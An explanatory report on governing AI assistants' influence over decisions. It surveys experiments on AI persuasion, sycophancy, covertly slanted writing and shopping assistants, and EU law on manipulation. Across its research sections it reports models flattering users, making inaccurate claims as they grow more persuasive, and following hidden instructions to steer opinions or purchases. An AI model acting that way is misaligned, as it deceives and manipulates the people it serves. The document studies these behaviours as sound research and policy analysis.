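# Governing the influence of AI assistants: disclosure, manipulation and human review

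## AI assistants and the ways they enter a person's decision

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer system that answers questions or carries out tasks for a person through conversation. People ask assistants for facts, drafts of letters, product comparisons and help with personal choices, and the replies can change what they believe or do. Lawmakers who want to govern that influence have mostly used four tools: a ban on manipulation, a notice that the person is dealing with an AI, disclosure of who gains from a recommendation, and a requirement that a human check the AI's output before it takes effect. Some of these rules are older than conversational AI, and experiments can help show whether any of them work.

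Many people already use AI when they shop, but far fewer want it to decide what they buy. The April 2026 survey in L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* (2026) found that 40% of Generation Z and 42% of millennials had used AI for shopping, against 28% of Generation X and 13% of baby boomers. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers in January and found that 31% would let an AI narrow down their choice of household supplies, but no more than 11% would let it make the purchase decision, even for cheap everyday goods.

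### How an assistant produces a reply

Most assistants run on a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text, computes what is likely to come next, adds a small piece, and repeats. A company first trains the model to predict a vast amount of existing text, from which the model learns grammar, facts and associations, such as which brands tend to appear near words of praise. The company then rewards some kinds of answer and discourages others, a stage called post-training, until the model can hold a useful conversation.

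When a user sends a message, the software around the model combines it into one text with the company's standing instructions, stored notes about the user, the conversation so far, and any web pages the assistant has fetched. The user normally sees only the conversation. The model writes its reply as a continuation of the full text, so anyone who can write into any part of that text can shift the reply, as can whoever chose the rewards in post-training.

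Developers can post-train a model for a specific task. *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a feature for which OpenAI further trained a small model on shopping tasks using reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI measures the feature's accuracy as the share of suggested products that meet the user's requirements, such as price or colour. This measure is sensible, but it can't account for requirements the user didn't think to mention.

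OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a general description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries under the Spec, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

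The standing instructions are called the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours. Outsiders can read little of this material. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, noted in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Even Anthropic publishes only one version for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. A person who asks Claude to search the web for a product therefore cannot look up the model's instructions.

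In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue. Promises about intentions are hard for outsiders to check, and the commitment doesn't cover the system messages that other companies write when they build on OpenAI's models.

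Stored information about the user influences decisions less visibly. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* gives the example of a user who wants a dog costume and has previously said they dislike clowns. ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes, though OpenAI acknowledges that the user might have been open to one.

The same help page lists other factors that determine which products appear, including prices and descriptions from outside suppliers and the answer the model generated before it looked at any search results. Leanings from training therefore affect the selection alongside current web content. OpenAI states that these product results are not ads and that its partnerships do not influence them. Even if this is true, the system must still pick a handful of products out of thousands, and the people who write the pages it reads have their own interests. Some shape web content so that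 AI systems will favour it, a practice called generative engine optimisation. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product advice, cites research on how vulnerable shopping agents are to this practice. The audit cautions that most of this earlier research used queries designed by researchers and direct connections to the models, not the apps that consumers use.

### An example: buying travel insurance

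Suppose a traveller asks an assistant which travel insurance to buy. The assistant asks what worries them most about the trip, and they say falling ill abroad. The assistant then presents two policies, recommends one, and offers to buy it.

Most of this is already happening. *VisitorsCoverage launches first ChatGPT travel insurance app* (Fox, 2026) described an app in which travellers explain their plans to ChatGPT, get quotes and compare cover, then complete the purchase on VisitorsCoverage's own platform. The British comparison site MoneySuperMarket added travel insurance to its ChatGPT app in August (Cuenca, 2026, *MoneySuperMarket adds travel to its ChatGPT app*). On 2 December, *MoneySuperMarket brings insurance price comparison to ChatGPT* (Visavadia, 2026) reported that the site was also bringing its insurance comparison to OpenAI's personal agents, called dots.

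The assistant shapes the traveller's choice at four points:

1. It picks the question. Asking about worries puts fear at the centre of the purchase. A question about budget, or about what the traveller's bank card already covers, would have started a different search.
2. It cuts the market down to two policies. The traveller can compare those two with some care, but probably never learns which ones dropped out, or why.
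3. It recommends. Here the order of the options matters, as do the adjectives and the choice of which drawbacks to mention. In ChatGPT's product listings the model itself writes labels such as "Budget-friendly", and OpenAI warns that these are not verified statements.
4. It offers to buy. Saying yes takes one word, while looking elsewhere takes an evening.

One small experiment suggests that the question alone can sway a decision, though it looks like the most harmless of the four. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, had a language model ask simulated shoppers one question each about a pair of products. A separate program then recommended one of the pair without knowing which product had a sponsor. With a neutral question, the program chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. When Li instructed the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's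 best feature and leave out its rival's best feature, the share rose to 70%. Twelve of the 40 shoppers ended up with a worse product by their own preferences, and none with a better one.

One of Li's cases shows how this happens. Headphone B is much more comfortable than headphone A, A is much better on another feature, and the two have equal battery life. The recommender asks the shopper only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about comfort will answer comfort, but so will one who cares most about the unmentioned feature and values comfort over battery life. The recommender therefore picks B for both, which is right for the first shopper and wrong for the second, even though nobody has lied.

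The experiment used simulated shoppers with invented numerical preferences, and the effect appeared only when the instruction was openly one-sided. No selections changed when Li told the questioner only that the platform would benefit from one product and asked it to stay helpful. The experiment shows a possible route of influence but is not evidence that any company uses it. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the one-sided conversations and found every final recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. The record therefore has to include the questions, because an inspector who read only the recommendation would miss the problem.

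A persuasive assistant can have a large effect on real people's choices. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book after a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4% when a search page only ranked sponsored books near the top.

### Adaptive prompting

In adaptive prompting, an assistant adjusts its questions, suggestions and framing to what the user says and what it infers about them. In the travel insurance conversation, the assistant might ask a traveller who fears illness about hospital costs, lead with the policy's medical limit, and describe the cheaper option as a gamble. If a traveller opens with "I just want something cheap", it might mention the excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays) and describe the same option as a bargain.

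A good human broker makes much the same adjustment, which is why most customers talk to one. The traveller may be unable to tell from the conversation whether the assistant is using the adjustment to learn what they need, which helps them, or to learn what will persuade them, which helps a seller at their expense.

The phrase has no settled legal meaning. It uses "prompting" for something the assistant does to the person, whereas the word normally means a person giving instructions to an AI, as in the glossary of the Open University's *Understanding legal regulation and compliance*. The nearest statutory wording is probably in California's law on companion chatbots (assistants able to sustain a social relationship with their users), which covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses", according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). But that wording helps to define a type of product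 rather than a form of influence, and the law has an exception related to customer service. *Worried about AI*, an essay from the policy institute CEPA, describes the same behaviour without using the phrase. It says that conversational AI adapts to individuals by drawing on stored profile data and probing them for more. Whether a particular conversation amounts to manipulation is a separate question, and legal definitions of manipulation differ.

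### Adviser, tool and agent

For most of the insurance conversation, the assistant advises a consumer. The person it influences also lives with the result and is free to ignore the advice.

Now suppose the traveller falls ill and claims for a hospital bill. An employee at the insurer opens the claim and sees a score and a recommendation to refuse it. The software is now a decision-support tool that influences the employee, but the consequences fall on the traveller, who may not know the tool exists. Telling the employee that the tool is an AI achieves very little, because the employee already knows. The employee's willingness to disagree with the recommendation is what protects the traveller, if anything does. The same is true when an official sees a ranking while deciding on a benefit or a visa.

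An AI agent carries out tasks with some autonomy. The assistant becomes an agent when the traveller says "yes, buy it". It has more autonomy if the traveller says at the outset "get me insured for Friday" and reads about the policy afterwards. There is then hardly any persuasion left to regulate, because the assistant chooses and buys the policy without consulting the traveller. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, gives a similar definition in a note of June 2026, which says that agents perceive, decide and act, and continue working after the first instruction. The firm adds that the industry has no single definition, and advises companies to look at what a service does rather than what it is called.

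### The laws and who must follow them

Five bodies of law come up repeatedly:

- The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, including certain kinds of manipulation, places heavier duties on high-risk systems, and requires transparency from others.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation of 2022, sets duties for online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces, with the strictest for the largest platforms and search engines. How far it reaches AI assistants is in dispute.
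- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data in the EU, which takes in whatever an assistant remembers about its user. It also restricts significant decisions about people that a machine makes alone.
- The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU law of 2005, forbids businesses to mislead consumers or pressure them unfairly, whatever technology they use to do it.
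- US state consumer law consists mainly of each state's own statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. Some states, California and New York among them, have added laws on companion chatbots.

Under the AI Act, it matters a good deal whether a company is a provider or a deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain both terms, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether or not users pay and even if the company is based outside the EU. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, meaning it decides what the system is for and how to use it.

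The company that offers the traveller's assistant is thus a provider. The traveller is neither a provider nor a deployer, because the definition of a deployer excludes purely personal, non-professional use. The insurer with the claims tool is a deployer, and the employee who works under its instructions is not a separate deployer. If the insurer had built the tool itself and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer. A comparison site with an app inside ChatGPT is harder to classify, because the site supplies the policies and prices while OpenAI supplies the assistant that the user talks to.

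Providers must design their AI systems so that people know they are talking to an AI. The European Commission applies this duty to agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy, but not to backend decision-support systems that show a result but allow no interaction. The traveller should therefore learn that an AI recommended the policy. The same rule doesn't require anyone to tell them that an AI scored their claim, although a separate duty on deployers would require the insurer to do so if the claims tool counts as high-risk.

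## How far conversation with an AI changes opinions and choices

Researchers have measured the influence of conversational AI most thoroughly in politics. In the usual experiment, they pay people to take part online, ask their opinion on an issue, and have them chat with a language model instructed to change it. A comparison group chats about something unrelated or doesn't chat at all. Both groups then give their opinion again, and the difference between the two groups' answers is the persuasive effect.

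The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Averaged across set-ups, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written.

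### What makes a model more persuasive

The researchers varied the models' size, post-training, instructions and information about the user. The table gives the gain from each, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Post-training aimed at persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
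| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the gap between them most likely comes from OpenAI's post-training. The gap is larger than the 3.2-point gain that the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers' method for making chatbots more persuasive used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose which one to send. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already heavily post-trained.

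Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive, contrary to a common fear about AI. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons behind it, and in some versions trained them on data that included age, gender and political party. No method gained more than one point in any experiment. But a model without a profile still responds to what the participant types, so some adaptation could happen in every conversation. The experiments measured only what a profile adds to this, and these profiles held much less information than months of someone's chat history would.

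Among eight persuasion strategies, supplying facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Some techniques from political psychology did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values. Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

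Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. An AI fact-checker, which the team validated against human professionals, rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate. But instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, which the researchers estimate would move opinion by 15.9 points, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims themselves don't seem to cause the persuasion, since telling a large Llama model to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones.

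Volume also seems to explain much of AI's advantage over people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The models were still more persuasive by 4.6 points. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. In a second round, the researchers coached the debaters and limited one group of models to human length and speed, and these models and the debaters were about equally persuasive. Participants were poor judges of accuracy, and whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to how much of what they read was false.

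### Elections, and what a shift of 3.9 points means

In a *Nature* paper of December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The chats raised support for the model's candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in the same issue. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Lin's team ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and another on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the shift reached double digits. Across countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, despite instructions to stick to facts.

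People who began as opponents moved most. Trump-leaning participants who talked to the pro-Harris model moved an average of 3.9 points towards Harris. This measures a change in strength of support, not the share of votes that changed. On a scale where 0 means complete support for Trump and 100 means complete support for Harris, someone who moves from 20 to 23.9 likes Harris a little more but still votes for Trump. The average would also be the same if everyone shifted by 3.9 points or if one person in ten shifted by 39 and the rest didn't move. Votes change only when people cross the middle of the scale and then turn out, so the effect on an election could be close to nothing or, if many voters are near the middle, larger than 3.9% of votes.

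*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026), a Yale study, compared chatbots with campaign advertising. It comes closer to measuring votes because it counts supporters. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5, both relative to people who watched something unrelated. The video lasted a minute at most, while a typical chat ran to seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot, so part of the chatbots' advantage may come from the extra time spent on the argument. For the minimum wage, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advert, so the researchers took the comparison from an earlier study.

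The Yale team also found that instructing a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In their second experiment, the instruction cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11, but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive. A regulator therefore can't assume that the same instructions are risky for every model.

### How long it lasts, and whether people act on it

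Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the chat, when effects are largest. In the 707-issue study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The longest follow-up was in the contest between models and human persuaders, where Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Most of the effect of a single chat wears off, but it may not have time to if a person uses the same assistant every day.

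Changing what people do seems to require different strategies from changing what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. After a chat of about seven minutes, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a comparison group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still worked. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause, so the chatbot mainly turned existing support into action.

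Charitable giving shows a similar gap between immediate and long-term effects. In the contest study, people gave an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children when a model persuaded them than when professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A short-lived effect still matters when the first decision is the one that counts, as with a signature or a purchase.

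### Writing assistants

An assistant can shift people's opinions just by suggesting how to continue their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with the biased assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

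In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the idea again with 2,582 people and other social issues. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). Most participants didn't notice the bias or its influence on them. The suggestions changed attitudes more when they appeared during writing than when the same material was shown as plain text, and warning people about the bias didn't reduce the effect.

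AI writing assistants can influence writers who accept only the suggestions they agree with. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted suggestions this way, but the assistant had already selected the ideas they judged. Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions. The same filtering can happen in search. In an experiment with 2,004 people, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that readers' views moved towards the stance of an AI summary, and moved further when the summary was at the top of the page.

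In the writing experiments, the researchers slanted the tool deliberately, so the results don't show how slanted ordinary writing tools are. But they suggest that an unintended slant from training could have the same effect.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. It arises without anyone asking for it because companies train models partly on what users like, and users often like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models answered that the poster was not at fault 51% of the time.

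The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model left people about one point more convinced that they were right, on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends. People also trusted the sycophantic model more. But both groups talked to an AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary assistant leaves people worse off than no assistant.

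*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who chatted with an AI assistant with people who decided alone. The 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share, and first said which way they were leaning. The assistant was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the reverse. A more sycophantic version of the assistant weakened this convergence but didn't leave people further apart than they would have been without a chat.

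The likely reason is that even flattering advice contained useful information, since people's answers also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Sycophancy probably does most harm where the assistant has no independent information to add. In a quarrel, for example, the model has only the user's side of the story, and in Cheng's experiment the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often.

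Conversation with an AI can also make people more confident without making them more correct. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a person who has a hypothesis and asks an assistant for evidence. A sycophantic assistant provides examples one would expect if the hypothesis were true, instead of drawing them from the true process. Even a perfectly rational person who treats these examples as unbiased evidence becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers, and those using an ordinary GPT model grew 5.4 points more confident in their own guess, a small effect.

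It is unclear whether the market will correct this. Given a choice, most participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) picked the sycophantic assistant, because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. But users in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, which was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models. People may already be getting roughly the amount of flattery they like. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues found in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) that telling people an assistant is sycophantic doesn't reliably reduce its influence on them.

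### Chatbots that reduce polarisation

Persuasive chatbots can also moderate opinions. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, a paper from the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2025) instructed GPT-4o to move Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on support for Ukraine. Among 811 participants, the average distance from the middle fell by 0.39 points more than in a comparison group, which Walter describes as a 20 percentage point reduction in polarisation. Most people didn't change their answer. The effect was still detectable a month later, in a survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study.

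The comparison chatbot had instructions to validate people's opinions and strengthen their confidence, which could have made the other chatbot look better. This probably matters little, since the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change in the comparison group.

Walter's second trial, on immigration, compared the chatbot with paid human persuaders and with a page of text. All three used the same list of arguments, and all three reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. This seems to conflict with the finding that conversation persuades more than text, unless the chatbot's usual advantage comes from making extra claims, which a fixed list of arguments would limit. The trial also had no untreated group, and because it excluded people who started in the middle, some of the apparent moderation may be random variation in participants'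 answers.

In these trials, moderate views count as better than extreme ones, which is debatable on many issues. Correcting false beliefs is a less debatable goal. A review of nine trials found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

### From paid participants to people who choose their own assistant

Nearly all these participants were paid to discuss a subject that researchers had picked. People who use an assistant at home choose the subject themselves, and it is rarely politics.

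Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by an AI assistant in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with web search and voice, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistants had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants had an unmodified assistant, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive chat on the subject.

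Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open chat moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The open chat would have shifted it by 21 points.

The main obstacle was getting the message to people. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more opportunities. Among users who did encounter it, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Passing mentions gave them little exposure to the message, with about 54 words of relevant text in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

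Although the influence was subtle, users of the altered assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. Salvi and colleagues found a similar trade-off with sponsored books, where telling the chatbot to hide its intent cut its success rate from 61.2% to 40.7%.

This is the best evidence so far on ordinary use, although the study conditions were somewhat different. Participants knew they were in a study and were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the model more chances to influence them than it would have in real life. On the other hand, the hidden instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not post-train the model to persuade, which a determined company might do.

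The result also depends on the subject. Before the main trial, Velez and colleagues paid the same users to discuss social media with the assistant, which had been instructed to present it favourably to some of them. That moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted assistant can therefore be effective when people discuss the subject with it, but they seldom discuss politics. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. But someone who asks which travel insurance to buy, or whether they were wrong to shout at their sister, has already raised a subject on which the assistant could influence them. The experiments on shopping and personal advice may therefore be a better guide to everyday influence than the political ones, although they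 also used paid participants.

### What the findings mean for rules

Based on the figures from the 707-issue study, a law barring assistants from using any stored information about a user to persuade them would remove about 0.4 points from an average political effect of 9.4 points. Limits on personal data alone would leave most of the measured effect in place, because the larger gains came from post-training and instructions.

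Such limits may still be worthwhile for other reasons. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek advice from a model every day for five days. They found that personalisation changed how people sought advice and shared information. A profile might affect how much people rely on an assistant even if it makes any one argument little more persuasive.

Rules aimed only at the largest models would also miss smaller persuasive ones, since the laptop-sized Llama became about as persuasive as a leading commercial model. A duty to be accurate would be worthwhile because it would remove false claims, but a model could still persuade people with many true claims that all support one side.

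That leaves the assistant's instructions, its training and its replies. Outsiders can rarely see the instructions or the training, but Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what an assistant writes, so auditors could look for it there. They would need to choose their questions well, because the altered assistant's hidden argument appeared in about one in thirty ordinary conversations, and much more often when the questions were about jobs or money.

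## The line between persuasion and manipulation in law

Experiments on persuasion measure how much an assistant influences people, but not whether it does so fairly. A chatbot that explains an insurance policy well and one that invents a deadline could persuade the same number of people to buy, and the law has to treat them differently.

### What manipulation means

Philosophers mostly use "persuasion" to mean giving people reasons and letting them judge. A nudge changes how choices are presented without removing any or changing their costs much, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. Deception means getting someone to believe something false. Manipulation is harder to define, and the definition affects which remedies make sense.

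*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator finds a weak point in how someone decides, such as a bias or a low mood, and exploits it without the person noticing. Deception counts as manipulation because the person doesn't know that the belief is false, but a threat doesn't, because its victim knows what is happening. If this account is right, telling people about the influence should remove much of the problem, which is the hope behind most disclosure rules.

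Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, explains why influence of this kind is easier online. The cafeteria manager arranges the fruit once for everybody, whereas a data-driven service can rearrange the options for each person, watch what they do and adjust again, while also learning from its other users. Yeung was writing about systems such as search engines, but the description fits an assistant that rewords its advice after every reply at least as well.

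Other philosophers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. The usual counterexample is the guilt trip. When a mother sighs that she will be alone again at Christmas, her son may know she is trying to make him feel guilty and still book the train. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulators have a kind of carelessness in common. They use whatever method will get the result they want, without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason.

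The two accounts differ on one method from the 707-issue persuasion study, in which a second model selected the draft replies most likely to change the participant's opinion. The replies were arguments, many of them accurate, and participants could read them in full, but the selection ignored whether the arguments were good. This looks manipulative on Klenk's account even if an on-screen notice explains the method, while on the hidden-influence account the notice might be enough to make it non-manipulative.

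### The ban in the AI Act

Two bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act concern manipulation, and both have applied since February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To find a breach of Article 5(1)(a), an authority must establish a technique, a distortion of behaviour, an impaired decision and significant harm.

The technique must be either subliminal, such as an image that flashes past too quickly to notice, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The Act doesn't define these words. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, give the example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. The Commission reads "purposefully" broadly and considers that the ban can cover a system whose manipulation nobody planned. It notes that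 a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or during post-training because people rated them highly.

The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. Because the effect is enough, an authority doesn't need to prove intent. The technique must distort behaviour by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, and it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

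Finally, the decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the Commission's guidelines, authorities should consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is reversible.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but does not separately require an impaired decision. The Commission includes temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt but excludes loneliness, reasoning that anyone can be lonely. Exploiting a lonely person could still breach Article 5(1)(a).

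The guidelines also describe lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to weigh it up and choose freely. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The Commission describes manipulation as relying on covert techniques in most cases. This is close to the hidden-influence account but allows for manipulation that isn't hidden, such as the guilt trip. A recital in the Act adds that common and lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. The Commission's examples of prohibited manipulation include a wellbeing chatbot that exploits its users' weaknesses and steers them into dangerous habits, such as hard exercise without rest or water.

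Goodwin's *From Dark Patterns to Fair Play* concludes that chatbots face minimal obligations under the Act unless they engage in explicitly manipulative practices. Even that may overstate the Act's reach in everyday commerce, because the harm must be significant, which excludes cases such as a traveller paying €30 too much for insurance. The Act's recitals accept that harm can accumulate over time, but it is unclear whether a small loss to each of a million travellers would count.

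### Consumer law and the average consumer

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is much easier to break. Broadly, a business breaks it by misleading consumers, putting undue pressure on them or falling short of professional standards, if this is likely to make the average consumer take a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have taken. The directive doesn't require significant harm. It also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, regardless of their effect on consumers.

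The average consumer is a legal fiction, a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about an Italian bank that offered insurance alongside personal loans, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. But it did not treat offering the two products together as always unfair.

The legal fiction of the average consumer works tolerably well for a poster or a web page, which everyone sees in much the same form. But an assistant writes different words for each person, so a court would have to imagine how an average consumer would have reacted to a conversation tailored to someone else. The directive allows a court to consider the average member of a particular group instead, such as children or the very old, but that helps only a little when the assistant has adapted to one person.

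Some critics want to change the legal fiction of the average consumer. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, asks lawmakers in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to redefine the term to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament, similarly told a committee in November that everyone is at risk because most people can be cheated online, according to *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

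A deeper objection is that the law examines one decision at a time. In *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief from May, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative design wears people down and gradually changes their habits and goals, so a court could clear each purchase and still miss the harm. They trace the problem to a conflict of interest, because the provider profits from time, attention and money that the user might prefer to keep. They propose banning any design that systematically subjects users to the provider's interests at the expense of their autonomy. The ban would suit an assistant that people consult every day, but a court would need a way to distinguish such a design from that of an ordinary business that wants its customers to come back.

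### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the directive (COM(2026) 1100). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to negotiate it before it can become law. It would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, cite a timetable on which it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

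Much of the European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is existing law moved from a directive into a regulation. It carries over the general ban on unfair practices, the rules on misleading and aggressive selling, and the existing blacklist. The move matters for enforcement because a directive works through 27 sets of national law, whereas a regulation applies directly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission wants to pursue some large cross-border cases itself, and can enforce only rules that apply directly.

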